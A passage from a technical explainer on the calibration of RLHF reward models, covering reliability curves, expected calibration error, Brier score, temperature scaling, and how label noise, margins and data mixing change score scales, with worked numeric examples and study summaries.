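Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by three, or dividing them by ten, doesn't change its rankings, so its accuracy stays the same on any test set. But the rescaling does change its predictions. A score difference of 1.1 predicts that 75% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Multiplying the scores by three raises that prediction to 96%, and dividing the original scores by ten lowers it to 53%. Accuracy can't be used to determine which of these percentages, if any, matches how people choose.

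Real reward models can also have nearly the same accuracy but different gaps between their scores. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same pairs with ordinary labels and with three kinds of softened label, which train the model toward less than full confidence. The softened labels shrank the average gap between scores by 10 to 18% but changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

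If a reward model is calibrated, people choose the favored response in 75% of the pairs where the model gives it a 75% chance of being chosen. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of AI systems that choose between fixed options, points out that calibration describes groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single one. Testing a single prediction would take many labels for the same pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) obtained ten labels for each of 1,000 test items, but they came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they measure its preferences rather than people's. Even with ten labels, a rate of 75% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

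### Reliability curves

The most direct check is a reliability curve, which groups held-out pairs by the difference $\Delta$ between their two scores and plots how often people preferred the higher-scoring response in each group. If the model is calibrated, the points fall on the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Points below this curve mean the model is over-confident, and points above it mean the model is under-confident.

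Bai and colleagues drew this plot for their reward models. The results for the model trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely. They concluded that this model's scores accurately encode the probability that people will prefer a response, "at least on-distribution with the training set".

Here is an invented example with 1,000 held-out pairs in three groups:

| Pairs | Score difference | Predicted | Observed | Gap | Gap × share of pairs |
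|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 55% | 54% | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 350 | 0.85 | 70% | 64% | 0.06 | 0.021 |
| 250 | 2.20 | 90% | 78% | 0.12 | 0.030 |

The model is over-confident, and increasingly so as the score difference grows. A preference rate of 78% corresponds to a score difference of 1.27, so the 2.20 in the last row is much too large. The observed rates are estimates, but the standard error in the last row is 2.6 percentage points, so the 12-point gap there is very unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point gap in the first row could easily be due to chance.

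### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{observed}(B_m) - \mathrm{predicted}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $M$ is the number of groups, or bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$. In the example, the last column adds up to an ECE of 0.055. The model's accuracy is the weighted average of the observed rates, 63.5%, and its average prediction is 69%. These also differ by 5.5 points, but only because every gap has the same sign. If a model is over-confident in some bins and under-confident in others, the two averages could match even when the ECE is well above zero.

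The same cancellation can happen inside a bin, where ECE doesn't detect it. Suppose a model predicts 75% for 100 pairs about code and 100 pairs about poetry, and is right on 90% of the code pairs and 60% of the poetry pairs. It is right on 75% of the pairs in the bin, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the model is 15 points off on each subject.

A low ECE also doesn't mean the predictions are informative. A model that was right on 63.5% of pairs and gave every pair a confidence of 63.5% would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish an obvious choice from a near-tie.

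The number of bins also affects ECE. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* notes that ECE is biased upward when bins hold few items, because random gaps in either direction add to it. If a perfectly calibrated model made the predictions in the example, chance alone would give it an average ECE of about 0.02, or about 0.04 with 15 equal bins instead of three. So an ECE of 0.04 on 1,000 pairs may indicate slight miscalibration or none, and an ECE is hard to interpret without the number of pairs and bins.

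### Which response comes first?

In a preference pair, the classes "first response" and "second response" are just positions, so swapping the responses turns a prediction of 70% into one of 30%. Most classification problems lack this symmetry because their classes are different things, such as "spam" and "not spam". *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, explains what the symmetry means for calibration.

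Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. Computing ECE on the pairs in that order would give an observed preference rate of 100% for the first response in every bin, including the bins where the model predicted 30%. The model in the example would get an ECE of 0.42, and a perfectly calibrated model would also get a high ECE. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a copy of every pair with the order and label reversed. The plot is then symmetric about the point where the predicted and observed rates are both 50%. Over-confidence appears as a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right, and under-confidence appears as an S-shape.

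Counting each pair in both orders gives the same ECE as putting the higher-scoring response first, as in the table above, if the bins are symmetric, because each gap appears twice with half the weight. The duplicates add no information, so the standard errors should still use the original number of pairs.

*RewardUQ* used this method on models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on three preference datasets and tested on the RewardBench benchmark. ECE was typically below 0.10. This result is somewhat optimistic because the team chose training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback validation data. The smaller models mostly made predictions close to 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

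### Brier score and log loss

Two other measures need no bins. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response in pair $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[o_i\ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

The log loss is the Bradley–Terry training loss, computed on held-out pairs. The example has a Brier score of 0.228 and a log loss of 0.655. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.25 and 0.693, so the model is only a little better than that. Some papers add the squared errors for both responses, which doubles the Brier score.

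Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains for the Brier score. ECE isn't proper, so a model can get a perfect ECE with uninformative predictions.

They are imperfect measures of calibration because they also depend on how predictable the labels are. If the example's model had predicted the observed rates of 54%, 64% and 78%, its Brier score would still have been 0.223. Miscalibration therefore accounts for only 0.005 of its actual score of 0.228, and the rest comes from disagreement among people and the model's inability to separate clear cases from close ones. As a result, a badly calibrated model tested on easy pairs can have a better Brier score than a well calibrated one tested on hard pairs.

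The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds almost 1 to the Brier sum, where 1 is the most any pair can add. It adds 6.9 to the log-loss sum, as much as ten predictions of 50%, and the log loss of a single pair has no upper limit. A few mislabeled pairs can therefore account for most of a very confident model's log loss.

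### Fitting a temperature

Developers can easily correct the over-confidence in the example by dividing every score by the same number, called the temperature, $T$, so that the predictions become $\sigma(\Delta/T)$. They choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on one set of held-out pairs, then measure calibration on another. They don't also fit a constant, because adding one to the score difference would favor whichever response came first.

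In the example, the best temperature is about 1.66, which lowers the three predictions from 55%, 70% and 90% to 53%, 62.5% and 79%. If new pairs showed the same observed rates, the ECE would fall from 0.055 to 0.012 and the log loss from 0.655 to 0.637. Accuracy and best-of-n choices would stay the same, but in reinforcement learning the KL penalty would weigh 1.66 times as much relative to the reward.

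*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports that fitting a single temperature cut expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out data from 0.204 to 0.037 without changing accuracy. The model it studies gives probabilities with its judgments but is not a reward model.

Lin and colleagues fitted temperatures for reward models on 11,026 pairs and tested them on 11,535 others with different prompts. After fitting, their standard Bradley–Terry model had a log loss of 0.514, a Brier score of 0.172 and an accuracy of 73.6%. They don't give the losses before fitting, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The size of the score gap is informative, though, because a model with the same accuracy that gave every pair a confidence of 73.6% would have a higher log loss, 0.577. Softened labels had shrunk the score gaps, but the log losses after fitting were all between 0.513 and 0.515, which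 suggests that the labels had mostly changed the scale of the scores.

A temperature can't reorder a wrongly ranked pair, and a single temperature can't correct errors that differ between kinds of prompt. In the example of code and poetry, the model is under-confident about one and over-confident about the other. These errors cancel out, so fitting one temperature leaves the scores unchanged. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) instead learns a temperature for each group of values that it associates with the labels, and averages them when a label belongs to more than one group. Using several temperatures only helps with differences that someone has thought to look for.

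Temperature scaling also cannot correct some predictions based on coarse outputs. If a generative judge gives two responses the same grade, the difference is zero and the prediction is 50% at any temperature. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a system that rounds its probabilities to two decimals and puts exactly 1.00 on one option in about three quarters of its answers, and changing the temperature cannot alter those probabilities either.

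More flexible methods can bend the curve as well as stretch it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated the predictions of publicly available reward models by histogram binning, which replaces every prediction in a bin with the rate observed in that bin on half of the data. In the example, this would turn 55%, 70% and 90% into 54%, 64% and 78%. But histogram binning corrects pair probabilities rather than scores, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. Flexible methods can also overfit. In the Laya study, isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve, had by far the lowest log loss on the data used for fitting. On new data it improved ECE but did not reliably improve log loss, while the single temperature improved both.

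The best temperature for one set of responses may be wrong for another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies reasoning models' confidence in their answers, reports its results on new tasks with both the original temperature and a refitted one. Reporting both also makes sense for a reward model whenever the policy has changed enough to write noticeably different responses.

### Benchmarks with four responses

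RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, gives four responses to most prompts and marks one as correct. The logistic formula covers only two responses. Its extension, the Plackett–Luce model, gives the probability that response $i$ is the best of the four as

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If four responses have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the top response has a 58% chance of being the best of the four and a 73% chance of beating the runner-up when only those two are compared. If all four scores are equal, each response has a 25% chance of being the best, compared with 50% when there are only two responses.

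Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, used this approach to measure the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the one category that allows several correct answers. Their appendix gives the formula with raw scores instead of their exponentials, which would produce negative probabilities whenever a score was negative. This is presumably a notation error, since they note elsewhere that models often output the logarithms of the quantities the formula needs.

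Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but a model could do well on one measure and less well on the other. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in those last two tasks because a small error can make a whole answer wrong.

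Part of the relationship between accuracy and calibration probably follows from arithmetic. If two models are both 80% confident on average, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 65%, the less accurate model will be worse calibrated. Fitting a temperature to each model before comparing them would show how much of the relationship remains.

ECE from four-way tests also can't be compared directly with ECE from pairs, because Thies and colleagues pool the predictions for all four responses. Suppose a model gives its top choice a 90% chance of being correct and the other three 3.3% each. If the top choice is correct 80% of the time and each of the others 6.7%, the gaps are 10 points for the top choice and about 3.3 for each of the others. They average 5 points, so the ECE is 0.05. A model that predicts 90% on pairs and is right on 80% has an ECE of 0.10. Thies and colleagues also prove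 that, in general, predictions can be calibrated for every pair but miscalibrated for the top choice, or the reverse.

### Probabilities and ratings for single responses

The measurements above concern comparisons between responses. A developer may instead want to know how likely a single response is to be good, for instance to decide whether to show it to a user. This requires a further step to convert the Bradley–Terry score into a probability, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

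*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a reward model that reads a response and directly outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. In training, the probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. A variant also learns from responses labeled bad (ratings 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9).

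On RewardBench, ECE was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% for the basic version of the reward model built from it and 5.2% for the variant. These figures measure calibration on the three quality levels, not on preferences between pairs. GPT-4o and people checked the reference labels. The variant had an advantage because it was trained on labels of this kind. The comparison also doesn't include a standard Bradley–Terry model. The accuracies reported alongside, 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9%, probably refer to quality levels too, because elsewhere in the paper the basic version is more accurate than the variant on RewardBench, at 91.3% against 88.9%.

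Touvron and colleagues at Meta had three annotators rate answers to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale, and compared the ratings with the Llama 2 reward models' scores. They describe the models as "well calibrated" with the human judgments, and take this as support for using the scores on individual responses, even though the models were trained only on pairs of responses.

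Agreement between scores and ratings is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure calibration. Doubling all the scores would leave their agreement with the ratings unchanged, but would turn a predicted preference of 75% into 90%. Agreement can also change while calibration stays the same. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 5 from the score of every response to another would not change the predicted preferences between responses to the same prompt. But a poor answer to the first prompt might then outscore an excellent answer to the second, so the scores would no longer track the ratings.

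### Other things called calibration

RLHF papers also use "calibration" for work that has little to do with preference rates. For example, "reward calibration" sometimes means removing the part of a score that depends on length or formatting. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change which response scores higher, and the corrected model may still be over-confident.

Other papers study the chatbot's calibration. A chatbot that says it is 80% sure should be right 80% of the time. One method for this has the confusingly similar name Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that the chatbot states a confidence $q$ with each answer and receives a reward of $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is correct and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore receives a reward of $-0.81$ if the stated confidence is 90%, and $-0.01$ if it is 10%.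 The method judges answers by whether they are correct and doesn't use human preferences.

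## How does the training data change a reward model's calibration?

Training data can change a reward model's predicted probabilities even when it hardly affects the rankings. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model was very well calibrated on helpfulness comparisons, but a model trained and tested on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident.

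The mixture contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues usually tested on 5% of their data, but they held out 35% for this analysis because a reliability curve requires many pairs at each score difference. The helpfulness model therefore had roughly 62,000 training pairs and 34,000 test pairs, while the mixed model had roughly 91,000 training pairs and 49,000 test pairs.

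The two models therefore differed in the subject and size of their training data and in their test sets. The mixed model may have been under-confident only on harmlessness pairs, in which case the added data did not worsen its predictions about helpfulness. Testing both models on the same helpfulness pairs would settle this. Bai and colleagues present the result as a plot, without reporting an ECE, and don't propose a cause.

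The quality of the responses may also affect calibration. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy drops among high-scoring pairs, but part of that drop would occur even with a perfectly calibrated model, because the two scores in such a pair tend to be similar. If the typical score difference is 1.1 among all pairs and 0.4 among high-scoring ones, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy falls from about 75% to 60%. The other two causes they suggest, subtler differences between responses and a shortage of excellent training examples, could also make the model miscalibrated. A separate reliability curve for the high-scoring pairs would show whether accuracy dropped more than the score differences implied.

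### Mixing several datasets

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, come closer to a controlled comparison because they tested the models trained on single datasets and those trained on a mixture on the same pairs. They used five public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, conversations in which volunteers wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies, answers that cite web sources, and summaries. They sampled or repeated the data to get about 40,000 training pairs from each. At each of four model sizes, they trained one reward model per dataset and another on all five together.

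| Parameters | Accuracy, separate models | Accuracy, mixed model | ECE, separate models | ECE, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 65.5% | 62.6% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| 7 billion | 69.4% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| 13 billion | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

The accuracies are averages over the five datasets, recalculated from the per-dataset figures because several of the paper's averages don't match those figures.

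Unlike the first version, the latest version of the paper concludes that the effect of mixing depends on model size, because larger models can accommodate diverse preferences and smaller ones have difficulty doing so. The accuracy figures support this, since mixing lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about three points and didn't lower that of the two largest. The calibration figures don't support it, because mixing raised ECE by half in the smallest model and doubled it in the largest. The models also differ in family, since the two smaller ones are Pythia models and the two larger ones are Llama 2 models.

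Some of this ECE is due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 on test sets of this size (900 to 2,400 pairs). The mixed models' ECE of 0.056 is clearly above this range, while the separate models' ECE is close to it.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher error to "over-rewarding", in which a model gives some responses extreme scores. This would be over-confidence, the opposite of what Bai and colleagues saw in their mixed model. ECE doesn't show whether a model is over- or under-confident, and the counts of extreme score differences only partly support the explanation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, mixing made the extreme differences larger on harmlessness pairs, where ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.039. On helpfulness pairs, mixing made them rarer and smaller, but ECE still rose from 0.008 to 0.018.

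A method called MORE changes how much each dataset counts in every training step. It chooses weights that make the combined update to the scoring layer as small as possible, so that conflicting updates partly cancel and what the datasets share remains. Across all five datasets, MORE lowered the mixed model's ECE from 0.057 to 0.046 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.056 to 0.050 at 13 billion. The second improvement is small enough to be due to chance, and accuracy fell by about half a point.

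### Wrong labels

Suppose that 88% of people prefer one of two responses, which is a log-odds of 2.0, and that labellers click the wrong button 10% of the time. The share of labels favoring that response is then $0.9 \times 0.881 + 0.1 \times 0.119 \approx 0.805$, or a log-odds of about 1.42. Training moves the score difference toward 1.42, not 2.0. In general, if a fraction $f$ of labels is wrong at random, a true preference rate $p$ becomes

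$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

| True log-odds | With 10% of labels wrong | With 30% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2.0 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4.0 | 2.05 | 0.81 |

Label noise shrinks large reward differences more than small ones. With 10% of labels wrong, even a unanimous preference gives a log-odds of only 2.2. A single fitted temperature can't fully undo this effect because it rescales all differences by the same factor.

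The test labels determine whether this counts as miscalibration. If the same careless workers labeled the test data, it contains the same mistakes and the model looks well calibrated. Measured against carefully checked labels, the model is under-confident, predicting about 80% when the correct probability is 88%.

If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the majority still favors the preferred response, so a reward model can in principle learn the correct ranking. But the wrong labels make the preference look weaker. With 30% of labels wrong, a 55% preference appears as 52%, and detecting it takes about six times as many labels.

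In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped a random share of the labels in four datasets, then trained four kinds of reward model on each. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 models kept at least 90% of their original accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's data kept only 79%. If that model started at 70% accuracy, it ended at about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper describes performance as unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped, which is generous given these results.

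Flipping some of the training labels moved the predicted probabilities toward 50% at every model size and on every dataset, yet calibration improved. For models trained on UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4, ECE on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Since wrong labels can't have made the predictions better informed, the original model was probably over-confident on these unfamiliar pairs, and the noise happened to shrink its score differences by a useful amount. Fitting a temperature could shrink them too, without any loss of accuracy.

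Predictions collapsed toward 50% sooner for models trained on Anthropic's data or on votes from Chatbot Arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with, but they didn't measure this. They also found that the two responses in Anthropic's pairs are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback. This could also explain the earlier collapse, since similar responses should have small score differences even when every label is right.

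### Divided populations

Disagreement between groups also shrinks score differences, even when no one mislabels a comparison. Suppose two groups of equal size compare the same two responses, and one group prefers the first response 90% of the time and the other 30%. The pooled rate is 60%. The log-odds are 2.20 for the first group, −0.85 for the second and 0.41 for the pool. A model that predicts 60% is perfectly calibrated for the pool but off by 30 percentage points for each group.

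A reward model's calibration also depends on the mix of labellers. If the first group makes up 80% of the eventual users, the overall rate rises to 78% and the model is 18 points under-confident, even though no individual's preferences have changed. The model can avoid this error only if something in the prompt, such as its language, indicates which group the user belongs to.

Incomplete training fits the under-confidence of Bai and colleagues' model better than the idea that the model averaged over two kinds of comparison it couldn't tell apart. They typically passed through the data once, and with a harder task to learn, the score differences may not have finished widening. A model that predicted the average rate should have looked calibrated, because their test pairs came from the same mixture as their training pairs. Measuring calibration at several points during training would test whether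 incomplete training was the cause.

### Labels that hide disagreement

Some ways of collecting labels remove the disagreement that noise and division add. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model scored the responses in 100,000 pairs, and they always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred.

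Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gold score difference of 1.1 should give the better response three labels out of four, but here it got all four. Training a smaller model on such labels keeps widening its score differences, and only the pairs it ranks differently from the gold model limit this. If it can identify the gold model's choice in 90% of a group of similar pairs with a gold difference of 1.1, its score differences for that group settle near 2.2, twice what they should be.

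Gao and colleagues recognized that these labels were miscalibrated because they left out the gold model's confidence. After their experiments, they rescaled the trained models' scores to fit a validation set labelled with probabilities. They had tried drawing each label at random according to the gold model's probability, which would have avoided the problem, but the results were noisier. The rescaling couldn't affect their best-of-n results. They expected little effect on reinforcement learning too, because their optimizer adjusts for the scale of the loss and they ran nearly all of those experiments without a KL penalty, which would have made the scale of the scores matter.

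A single human label is just as one-sided on paper, with one winner and one loser, but it doesn't create the same bias. If 75% of people prefer a response, a randomly chosen labeller picks it 75% of the time. Over many similar pairs the labels preserve the disagreement. Majority votes don't preserve it:

| Label used for training | Share of labels favoring the response | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
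| One person | 75% | 1.10 |
| Majority of three | 84% | 1.69 |
| Majority of five | 90% | 2.16 |

If a developer collects five opinions on each comparison but trains only on the majority choice, the labels are cleaner but the reward model becomes over-confident. Training on the proportion of votes for each response would avoid this.

AI labels can have the same effect. If people split 75 to 25 on a pair of responses but an AI judge picks the same one every time, a reward model trained on the judge's labels learns the judge's certainty. It may then be well calibrated for the judge but over-confident about people. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 of Anthropic's training pairs 12 times each. They sorted the pairs by the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, then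 divided them into fifths. In the fifth with the largest differences, GPT-4 was unanimous on over half of the pairs, and those verdicts matched the human labels 83% of the time. In the bottom fifth, it was unanimous on fewer than 40%. On the bottom-fifth pairs where GPT-4's verdicts were most evenly split, its majority verdict matched the human label less than half the time.

GPT-4 was less consistent on pairs to which the reward model gave similar scores, which is reassuring. But repeated answers from one AI model measure how variable that model is, not how much people would disagree. Shen and colleagues' datasets can't isolate the effect of AI labels, because the prompts and responses differ as well as the labellers. Isolating that effect would require training one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs.

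### Leaving out near-ties

Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest available strength of preference. This filtering can exaggerate the differences between a reward model's scores. Suppose that 60% of workers prefer response A and 40% prefer B, but half of A's supporters feel strongly enough for their labels to be kept and only a quarter of B's do. The remaining labels then favor A by 30 to 10, or 75%, and the score difference rises from 0.41 to 1.10. The model predicts the choices of people with a definite opinion and is over-confident about everyone else's.

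Lin, Lu and colleagues removed near-ties in a different way. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, ranked the training pairs by the size of its score differences, and kept the top 40 to 90%. For comparison, they trained other models on random samples of the same sizes. Accuracy on 1,000 test pairs was similar either way, but the average probability that the model gave to the response people had chosen rose as they removed more near-ties and fell as they removed more pairs at random.

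Lin, Lu and colleagues call this average "calibrated accuracy" and treat the increase as an improvement, but it only shows that the model became more confident. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give the higher-scoring response in every pair a 75% chance of being chosen. It would assign 75% to the chosen response three quarters of the time and 25% otherwise, an average of 62.5%. Doubling its scores would raise that average to 70% but make the model badly over-confident. A reliability curve would be needed to show whether the added confidence improved their model's calibration or made it over-confident.

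Their theoretical argument for removing near-ties has a gap as well. They compare the loss from a single label with the loss from the full preference rate, and conclude that the error is smallest when preferences are strong and uniform. The derivation multiplies two averages as if the quantities behind them were independent, though both depend on the score difference. Without that step, the error for a single pair with score difference $\Delta$ is

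$$\big(\Delta \cdot \sigma(-\Delta)\big)^2$$

which is zero for an exact tie and largest near $\Delta = 1.3$, a preference of about 78%. Near-ties may still be poor training data, since their labels carry little information about which response is better, but this formula isn't the reason.

### Repeated passes over the data

Training on the same comparisons more than once can also widen score differences. If the network initially treats 100 pairs alike and each has a true preference rate of 75%, about 75 labels go one way and 25 the other on the first pass, and the score difference moves toward 1.1. On later passes, the network can begin to memorize individual pairs. Each pair has only one label, so training can keep widening the score difference in favor of the response labeled as preferred. If this effect carries over to new pairs of the same kind and they get a difference of 3, the model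 predicts 95% when the correct rate is 75%.

This damage is expected in theory, but the experiments measured other outcomes. Gao and colleagues found that four passes instead of one made no difference to the gold score that a policy reached, whereas four times as much data in a single pass helped substantially. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found that two passes gave better accuracy than three on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but three gave better accuracy on RewardBench 2. The gains from the third pass came mostly from spotting off-topic answers. The team suspects that the model was learning a useful general skill and overfitting at the same time. Neither study compared reliability curves after different numbers of passes, so the size of the effect on calibration remains unknown.

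### Margins and other uses of preference strength

Many labellers say how much better the chosen response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have tried to include this in the loss. Llama 2's training subtracted a margin from the score difference. In one version, the margin was 3, 2, 1 or 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. A third method replaces the label with a probability, such as 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%.

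All three affect the scale, and in different directions. Consider the margin. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefers one response and every judge states the same strength, with margin $m$, the opposing forces balance when

$$p\,\sigma(m-\Delta) = (1-p)\,\sigma(m+\Delta)$$

With $m = 0$, this gives the usual log-odds. With $p = 0.75$ and $m = 2$, the score difference is 2.71 and the model predicts a 94% preference. The table gives the score difference under each method for the same 75% preference.

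| Strength stated by every judge | Plain Bradley–Terry | Margin | Multiplied loss | Probability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1.10 | 3.70 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Better | 1.10 | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Negligibly better | 1.10 | 1.10 | – | 0.30 |

Margins make the model over-confident. Probability labels make it under-confident because disagreement enters twice, through the split among judges and through the softened label. Multiplying the loss by a weight has no effect here because both sides get the same weight, but it does when the sides differ in strength. If the 75% say "significantly better" and the 25% say "slightly better", weights of 3 and 1 turn the 75 to 25 split into 225 to 25, and the score difference rises to 2.20.

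A single temperature can't correct for the margins either, because the amount of stretch depends on a rating that new responses don't have. These figures follow from the formulas and assume a network that fits its data perfectly. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* measured the shrinkage from softened labels in real models. Margins need the same kind of test, comparing models trained on identical pairs with and without the margin, before anyone fits a temperature.

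Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these margins and weights by intuition, and must choose again whenever the rating scale changes. Their alternative learns the boundaries between ratings from the data. If the learned boundaries around "about equal" are −0.5 and 0.5, and the first response scores 1.1 higher than the second, the model predicts that roughly 65% of judges will prefer the first, 19% will call them equal and 17% will prefer the second. Among judges who choose a side, 79% prefer the first, compared with 75% under plain Bradley–Terry. Converting a score difference into a preference rate therefore requires the boundaries as well as the scores.

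On held-out data, about 85% of this method's predictions of preference strength were within one level of the human rating, and its benchmark accuracy was competitive with or better than that of the hand-set methods. Being within one level is a lenient standard when the scale has only a few levels, and it doesn't test whether the predicted preference rates are accurate. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that when a model can place every training example in its correct interval, the loss has no finite best solution, so they add a penalty that keeps the values bounded. In that case, the strength of the penalty helps determine the scale of the scores.

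*WildReward* (2026) also learns from ordered ratings, which it extracts from users' conversations with chatbots. It tests calibration on a benchmark after fitting a scale and a constant to half of the pairs. This is a reasonable way to judge how useful the model's confidence could become, but the fitting removes most of the training data's effect on the scale.

Kaufmann and colleagues infer how strong a preference is from indirect signals, such as how quickly the labeller answered. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks comparisons by such a signal and trains the model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. It compares signals only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one labeller, because some people answer faster than others. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

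Experiments on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments of each pair, tested three signals, with 30 runs of each experiment: agreement among the four annotators, the strength of preference they stated, and their response time. Agreement worked best, raising performance on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry and matching the plain model's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$). Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators also spent time writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

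Part of the benefit on MultiPref came from the form of the loss. On held-out MultiPref pairs, ResponseRank beat a Bradley–Terry model trained for three passes, even when ResponseRank's strength rankings were random. This advantage didn't carry over to RewardBench 2. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret the advantage as protection against overfitting.

ResponseRank also proposes a way to measure whether a model has learned the strength of preferences, which is to correlate the absolute differences between its scores with the true absolute differences. This works in simulations, where the true values are known, and the ResponseRank method did better on it than Bradley–Terry. But like accuracy, the correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so a high value doesn't show that a model is calibrated.

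A margin can also come from the model itself. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters in *ChARM*. For each pair, they calculate how much more probability the network assigns to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and use the result as the margin. They reason that a network that writes convincingly in character is also good at judging such writing. Their reward model did 13% better than a conventional Bradley–Terry model at ranking role-play responses. The full method also adds training pairs that the model selects from unlabelled data, so the margin doesn't account for all of that gain.

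This margin changes sign when the label does, which makes its effect on the scale easy to calculate. If the margin is $m$ when the favored response wins and the network's estimate of it stays fixed, the score difference settles at

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + m$$

For a 75% preference, a margin of 1 gives a score difference of 2.1 and a prediction of 89%, while a margin of −1 gives 0.1 and 52%. The score is now the sum of how often people prefer the response and how natural its wording is according to the network. This may well improve the rankings when preference labels are scarce, but the difference now gives the preference rate only after one subtracts the margin.

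## Why can scores from separately trained reward models not be compared directly?

Developers often replace one reward model with another, or combine several. It is tempting to assume that a score of 3 means the same thing in each of them, but it usually doesn't. Suppose that three reward models, A, B and C, score the same two responses to one prompt:

| Reward model | First response | Second response | Difference | Predicted preference for the first |
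|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 75% |
| B | −0.4 | −1.5 | 1.1 | 75% |
| C | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 90% |

All three models rank the first response higher. A and B also make the same prediction, even though B gives the better response a lower score than A gives the worse one. Each of B's scores is A's score minus 3.5, so B differs from A only in offset. Each of C's scores is twice A's score minus 1, so C differs from A in both offset and scale.

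Shifting and stretching the scores would remove differences in their zero point and scale. It would not make the scores comparable if the models had learned different preferences, or if they made different mistakes on responses unlike their training data.

### Offset

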